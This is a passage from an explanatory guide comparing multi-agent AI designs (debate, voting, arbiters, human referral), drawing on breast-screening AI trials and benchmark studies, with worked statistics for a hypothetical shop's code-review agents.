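| Initial readings by people | 46,038 | 23,019 | 45,166 | 22,583 |
| Cases arbitrated | 891 (3.9%) | 2,158 (9.4%) | 2,558 (11.3%) | 3,125 (13.8%) |

The AI halved the number of initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at the first centre and 22% at the second. Warren and colleagues estimated savings in reading time of 36% and 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Applying that assumption directly to the counts in the table gives about 33% and 34%. The AI also could not read 8.7% of the original cases, such as those of women with implants, and these would still need two human readers. Live use might need even more arbitration, because simulations based on past data can underestimate it, according to *Human–AI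 interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

Accuracy hardly changed with the AI. The process recalled 49.2% of the women who had cancer, compared with 48.0% for two human readers, and correctly cleared 96.8% of those without it, compared with 96.5%. The 49.2% and 48.0% figures are low because they include cancers that doctors didn't find until symptoms appeared or the women were screened again three years later.

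The AI flagged many of those later cancers. Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged about 473 of the 723 cancers when the AI was one of the readers, compared with about 403 when both readers were people. Arbitration removed most of that difference, and the final process with the AI recalled only about nine more women with cancer than the process with two people. Among cancers found through symptoms between screenings, the share flagged with the AI fell from 32.4% before arbitration to 8.8% after.

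In all, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer. They had good reason to doubt some of these warnings, because the AI had failed to mark the cancer in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could check the location. Most of the cases the arbitrators read (8,148 of 8,732) were of women without cancer, and they correctly overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. A centre could have fewer cases to arbitrate if it chose a stricter threshold for the AI, at the risk of missing more cancers.

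### When the reviewer is wrong

The screening result shows why h in the threshold formula must be estimated carefully. Cases that divide the agents tend to be harder than average, so a reviewer's error rate on ordinary cases is probably too low to use. If the shop's engineer is wrong on 15% of referred changes instead of 2%, the threshold rises from 10% to 23%. The shop would then do better to refer fewer changes and give the engineer more time for each.

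Reviewers can also follow the machine too readily. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 sets of X-rays, half from women with cancer, with and without an AI system's assessment.

| | Cancers missed (of 379) | False alarms (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 61 | 126 |
| Radiologists with AI | 84 | 57 |
| AI alone | 118 | 15 |

With the AI's assessment, the radiologists missed 23 more cancers and raised 69 fewer false alarms, so both figures moved closer to the AI's own. They made fewer mistakes in total, 141 compared with 187, but this is an improvement only if one missed cancer is less serious than three false alarms.

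If reviewers copy the AI, referral adds work without adding a second opinion. Having people record their own judgement before they see the AI's output can reduce copying. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, human readers, including the one who settled their disagreements, could not see the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI recommended it, two or three senior readers looked at the case again with the AI's markings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement, in which radiologists saw the AI's results only at a later consensus meeting.

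The shop could hide the five agents' votes until the engineer has entered a verdict, and then show the strongest objection to that verdict. It could also slip a few changes with known faults into the engineer's queue. The share the engineer misses would estimate h for faulty changes, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Errors that nobody refers

A human reviewer, however accurate, can correct only the cases that are referred. In Warren and colleagues' study, neither reader flagged about 250 of the 723 cancers when one reader was the AI, or about 320 when both were people. None of these cases went to arbitration at either centre. Some of the cancers may not have been visible at the time, so better readers would not necessarily have found them all.

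A trigger that does not depend on disagreement can catch some of these cases. The consensus meetings just described also reviewed every case the AI gave its highest risk score, even if both radiologists had cleared it. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which the AI's risk score determined how many people read each case. There were 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

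In the shop, a similar rule would send the engineer every change that touches the checkout code, whether or not the agents agree. The shop should also have the engineer check a random sample of the changes on which the agents agree. With the two agents from the start of this section, checking 5% of the 8,800 agreed changes would take 37 hours and find about 20 of the 400 errors. Fixing those 20 would not make the system much more accurate, but the shop could use the sample to estimate the error rate among agreed changes to within about two percentage points. If the rate were above the threshold, the shop would know that agreement was not a good enough reason to skip the engineer.

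## Testing a design against a simpler one at equal cost

A panel can score higher than a single agent just because it does more work. To find out whether a debate or an arbiter is worth having, the designer has to compare it with simpler designs that take the same money and time. Researchers have often skipped this step. Motger and colleagues concluded that researchers had settled on a narrow set of debate designs by convention rather than by systematic comparison.

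The designer should first decide what the panel is for, because the purpose determines the measure. For accuracy, the measure is the share of right answers. For a warning system, it could be the error rate among the cases the system decides alone, with every design deciding the same share of cases alone. For competing goals, the shop could use the total cost of wrong releases, needless delays and the engineer's time. Writing the plan down before the test makes it harder to switch later to a measure that makes the design look better. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, published their plan before the test and dated every change to it.

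### Setting an equal budget

Suppose the shop's five agents each give a first answer and then debate for three rounds. That makes 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 model calls, so the obvious comparison is a vote over 20 separate samples. But the debating agents also read one another's answers, which uses more tokens. If the question and code take up 1,000 tokens, each answer takes 500, and every agent rereads all five answers in each round, token use is as follows.

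| | Vote, 20 samples | Debate, 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 20,000 | 57,500 |
| Tokens written | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost, if a written token costs five times as much as one read | 70,000 | 107,500 |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | 1 | 4 |

Each extra sample uses 3,500 units, so the debate's budget would be enough for a vote over 30 samples. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) recommends the same kind of accounting, in which a message counts against the budget when it is written and again when it is read.

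*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine samples. The two designs wrote almost the same number of tokens, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

The comparison needs a time limit as well as a token limit, because token counts don't measure the delay when one call can't start until another finishes. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), the multi-agent tasks took the longest even though single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average. The single agents had been given more token-heavy tasks, which is a reason to run every design on the same cases.

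Two designs with the same token limit may use different numbers of tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) limited the tokens that models could use for reasoning before they answered. With a limit of 1,000, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent produced about 260 tokens of visible reasoning per question, while a chain of agents built on the same model produced about 530. The designer should therefore record how many tokens each design actually uses.

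### Choosing the rivals

A designer should compare the panel with the best single agent, the same agent given more time to reason, and a plain vote. The first comparison shows whether a panel is needed, the second whether extra computation explains the gain, and the third whether the agents do better by reading one another's answers. If the panel mixes models, the vote should use the same models in the same proportions.

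Almost any panel of agents can look good when compared with a weak alternative. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*), Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, using about six calls per question. No method clearly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, though many of the comparisons were ties. The table averages their GPT-4o-mini results over the seven benchmarks on which they also tested voting. The debate method in the table is the one Du and colleagues introduced.

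| Design | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 74.0% |
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 79.0% |
| Vote among step-by-step answers | 80.4% |
| Debate | 77.7% |
| Debate with step-by-step instructions | 80.5% |
| The same, mixing GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% |

Debate scores higher than answering directly but lower than step-by-step reasoning. When the debaters are given the same step-by-step instructions, debate and voting score equally well. Ordinary debate's low scores are therefore due to its instructions as well as its design, and the headline result somewhat understates how well debate works.

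The mixed debate scored highest, and Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing models. But they did not compare the debate with a vote by the same two models. Ferreira and colleagues ran this comparison for 80 teams of three small models. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a difference of 1 point (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6). The benefit of mixing models may therefore come from having different answers to choose from rather than from debate.

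### Keeping some cases for the test

A debate has many settings, such as the number of agents, the number of rounds and the wording of the instructions. Suppose a designer tries 20 combinations of settings on 100 questions, and each combination has a true accuracy of 80%. If their scores vary independently, the best will score about 87% by luck. The designer should therefore choose the settings on one group of cases and report the result on another. The shop could tune its panel on older code changes and test it on newer ones. The designs it is compared with should get the same opportunity for tuning.

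In an early comparison, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) tested debate and other methods with GPT-3.5 on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. It compared the methods by their best scores, and none came first on all seven sets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Du and colleagues' debate method scored 64%, self-consistency scored 60%, and Medprompt, which combines several answers without debate, scored 65%.

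They then chose each method's settings using other datasets of the same type. On medical questions, Medprompt and self-consistency now scored highest. On the other questions, a single agent beat every method except self-consistency and a debate method called Multi-Persona. Smit and colleagues suggested that debate might not be worse than other methods, only harder to tune. That difficulty is still a disadvantage for a designer with few scored cases to tune on.

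### Comparing the designs case by case

Suppose the shop runs a debate and a vote of equal cost on the same 500 questions. Both are right on 370 and both are wrong on 80. The debate alone is right on 30, and the vote alone is right on 20. The debate therefore scores 80% and the vote 78%.

The 450 questions on which the designs did equally well cannot show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 50:

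(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 2

If the designs were equally accurate, a statistic this large would occur about 16% of the time. An exact calculation, which treats the 50 questions as coin tosses, gives 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the debate's lead runs from −0.8 to 4.8 percentage points, so debate could be slightly worse than the vote or clearly better. With this much disagreement between the designs, the shop would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point lead. Until it has them, the vote is the sensible choice because it is faster and less can go wrong with it.

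Treating the scores as if they came from two different sets of questions would widen the interval to between −3 and 7 points, because it ignores the fact that most questions were easy for both designs or hard for both.

In a clearer case, Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and a chain of agents 1,175 questions that each required linking four facts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the chain wrong on 124 questions, and the reverse was true on 72. The McNemar statistic is 13.8, and a value at least that large would occur in about 2 of 10,000 tests if the designs were equally accurate. With a Qwen model, the counts were 96 and 60, which gives a statistic of 8.3 and a probability of about 0.4%.

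A hard question tends to be hard each time it is run, so running 500 questions three times does not give 1,500 independent cases. Yang and Shi ran each task three times, averaged the results for each task, and calculated their margins of error from the variation between tasks.

### Finding out what went wrong

An overall score shows which design did better but not why. A few further counts can help the designer find the fault.

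| Count | Likely fault | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion loses many right answers | Agents give way to the group | Require evidence before an agent changes its answer, or vote without discussion |
| Discussion repairs few wrong answers | Agents share errors or cannot check one another's claims | Use different models, or give the agents tests and sources |
| The arbiter's overrides hurt more often than they help | The arbiter is less reliable than the majority it overrules | Call it only on close votes |
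| The final score is far below best-of-set accuracy | The system often has the right answer but does not select it | Improve the arbiter or the voting rule |
| Best-of-set accuracy is itself low | No agent finds the answer | Add information or different agents |
| Software cuts off or cannot read many answers | The test is measuring a technical failure | Fix the software and run the test again |

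Suppose the first vote in the shop's debate is right on 385 of the 500 questions. The discussion then corrects 35 wrong answers but changes 20 right ones to wrong, which gives the final 400. If at least one agent gave the right answer at some point on 440 questions, choosing better among the agents' answers could gain up to 40 more.

Zhang and colleagues compared their five methods with a single direct answer, counting the wrong answers each method corrected and the right answers it made wrong. Three methods made many changes of both kinds, and the other two made fewer of both. Making agents more likely to change their answers will therefore not necessarily raise accuracy.

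A debate can correct more mistakes than it introduces and still do worse than a vote of equal cost. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, discussion corrected 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities when all the agents used one model and 63.7% when they used different models. Corrections outnumbered harmful changes in both cases. But the first round had only three answers, while the vote of equal cost had nine, so the vote could correct many of the same mistakes without any discussion.

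Tran and Kiela found 124 cases that only their single Gemini agent got right. In 23 of them, the chain of agents had mentioned the correct answer in its reasoning but gave a different final answer. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts had exceeded the amount of text their models could read, without producing an error message. Debate appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting until they fixed this, after which the two were level.

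### Question-answering under equal budgets

Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small open models on 100 questions per task. They chose small models partly because strong ones already answer nearly all the questions on common benchmarks correctly, so debate can improve little. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
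| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Only the difference between debate and voting on CommonsenseQA was too large to attribute to chance. Voting also had the smaller total budget. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the agents' first exchange of answers and stayed flat after that. The shop could probably cut its three debate rounds to one, which would halve the number of calls.

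These results explain an apparent conflict with *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), in which ordinary debate beat single agents on most datasets, because those agents answered directly or step by step, without a vote. Debate also beat a single agent in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, and lost its advantage only when the competing method could vote. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave debate and voting the same maximum budget and found debate slightly ahead on average, though many of its wins were offset by losses.

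Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs, including debate, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Averaged over four models, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0% when the limit was 100 reasoning tokens. This is weak evidence for debate, because such a small limit left almost no room to reason. The single agent led by 41.8% to 38.8% at 1,000 tokens, and by only 42.6% to 42.0% at 10,000.

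There were exceptions in which debate scored higher than the single agent. On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of debate's lead may have come from getting the model to use more of its token budget.

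Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information. Summarising or passing on C cannot add information about Y, so an ideal reader of C would do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. Real models are not ideal readers, however, and may overlook what matters in a long or confusing text. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the input tokens with random ones, the chain of agents beat the single agent. When they replaced 30%, the single agent was still ahead.

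### Tasks that require tools and many steps

The largest differences appear in tasks where agents search, use software and act over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design. In one design, an orchestrator assigned work to other agents and combined the results. In another, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. The table shows average success rates (%) for five of the six benchmarks.

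| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The financial tasks split naturally into parts, so one agent could read company filings while another searched the news. The Minecraft tasks often needed only a few steps in a fixed order, and dividing them wasted effort. The largest gain therefore seems to come from dividing the work among agents rather than having several agents make the same decision.

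Kim and colleagues matched the designs at an average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. But they also report overheads of 58% to 515% for the multi-agent designs, so total computation was probably not equal. They did not include a plain vote. Their design without communication only joined the agents' outputs together.

Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best multi-agent design would help in 15 of 16 checks, though each check used only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of around 20 points. The effect behind the rule was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark. Debate's gain on office tasks does not fit the rule, because the single agent already scored 62.9% on them.

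Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared a single agent with a team of an orchestrator, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. They limited the tokens the team could write in each conversation, based on the single agent's use. They did not count tokens read. The single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote, so counting them would mostly have penalised the team for repeated instructions.

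The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. According to the rule, the team should have won in two of the combinations, but it lost those by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

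This is strong evidence against that team, but weaker evidence against teams in general. The orchestrator planned without seeing descriptions of the database tools. When told to change records, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. With a different simulated customer, the team won by 10 points instead of tying. Yang and Shi also used smaller models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and Ferreira and colleagues used small models to compare debate with voting. A designer who plans to use one of the leading models of 2026 should therefore repeat the test with that model.
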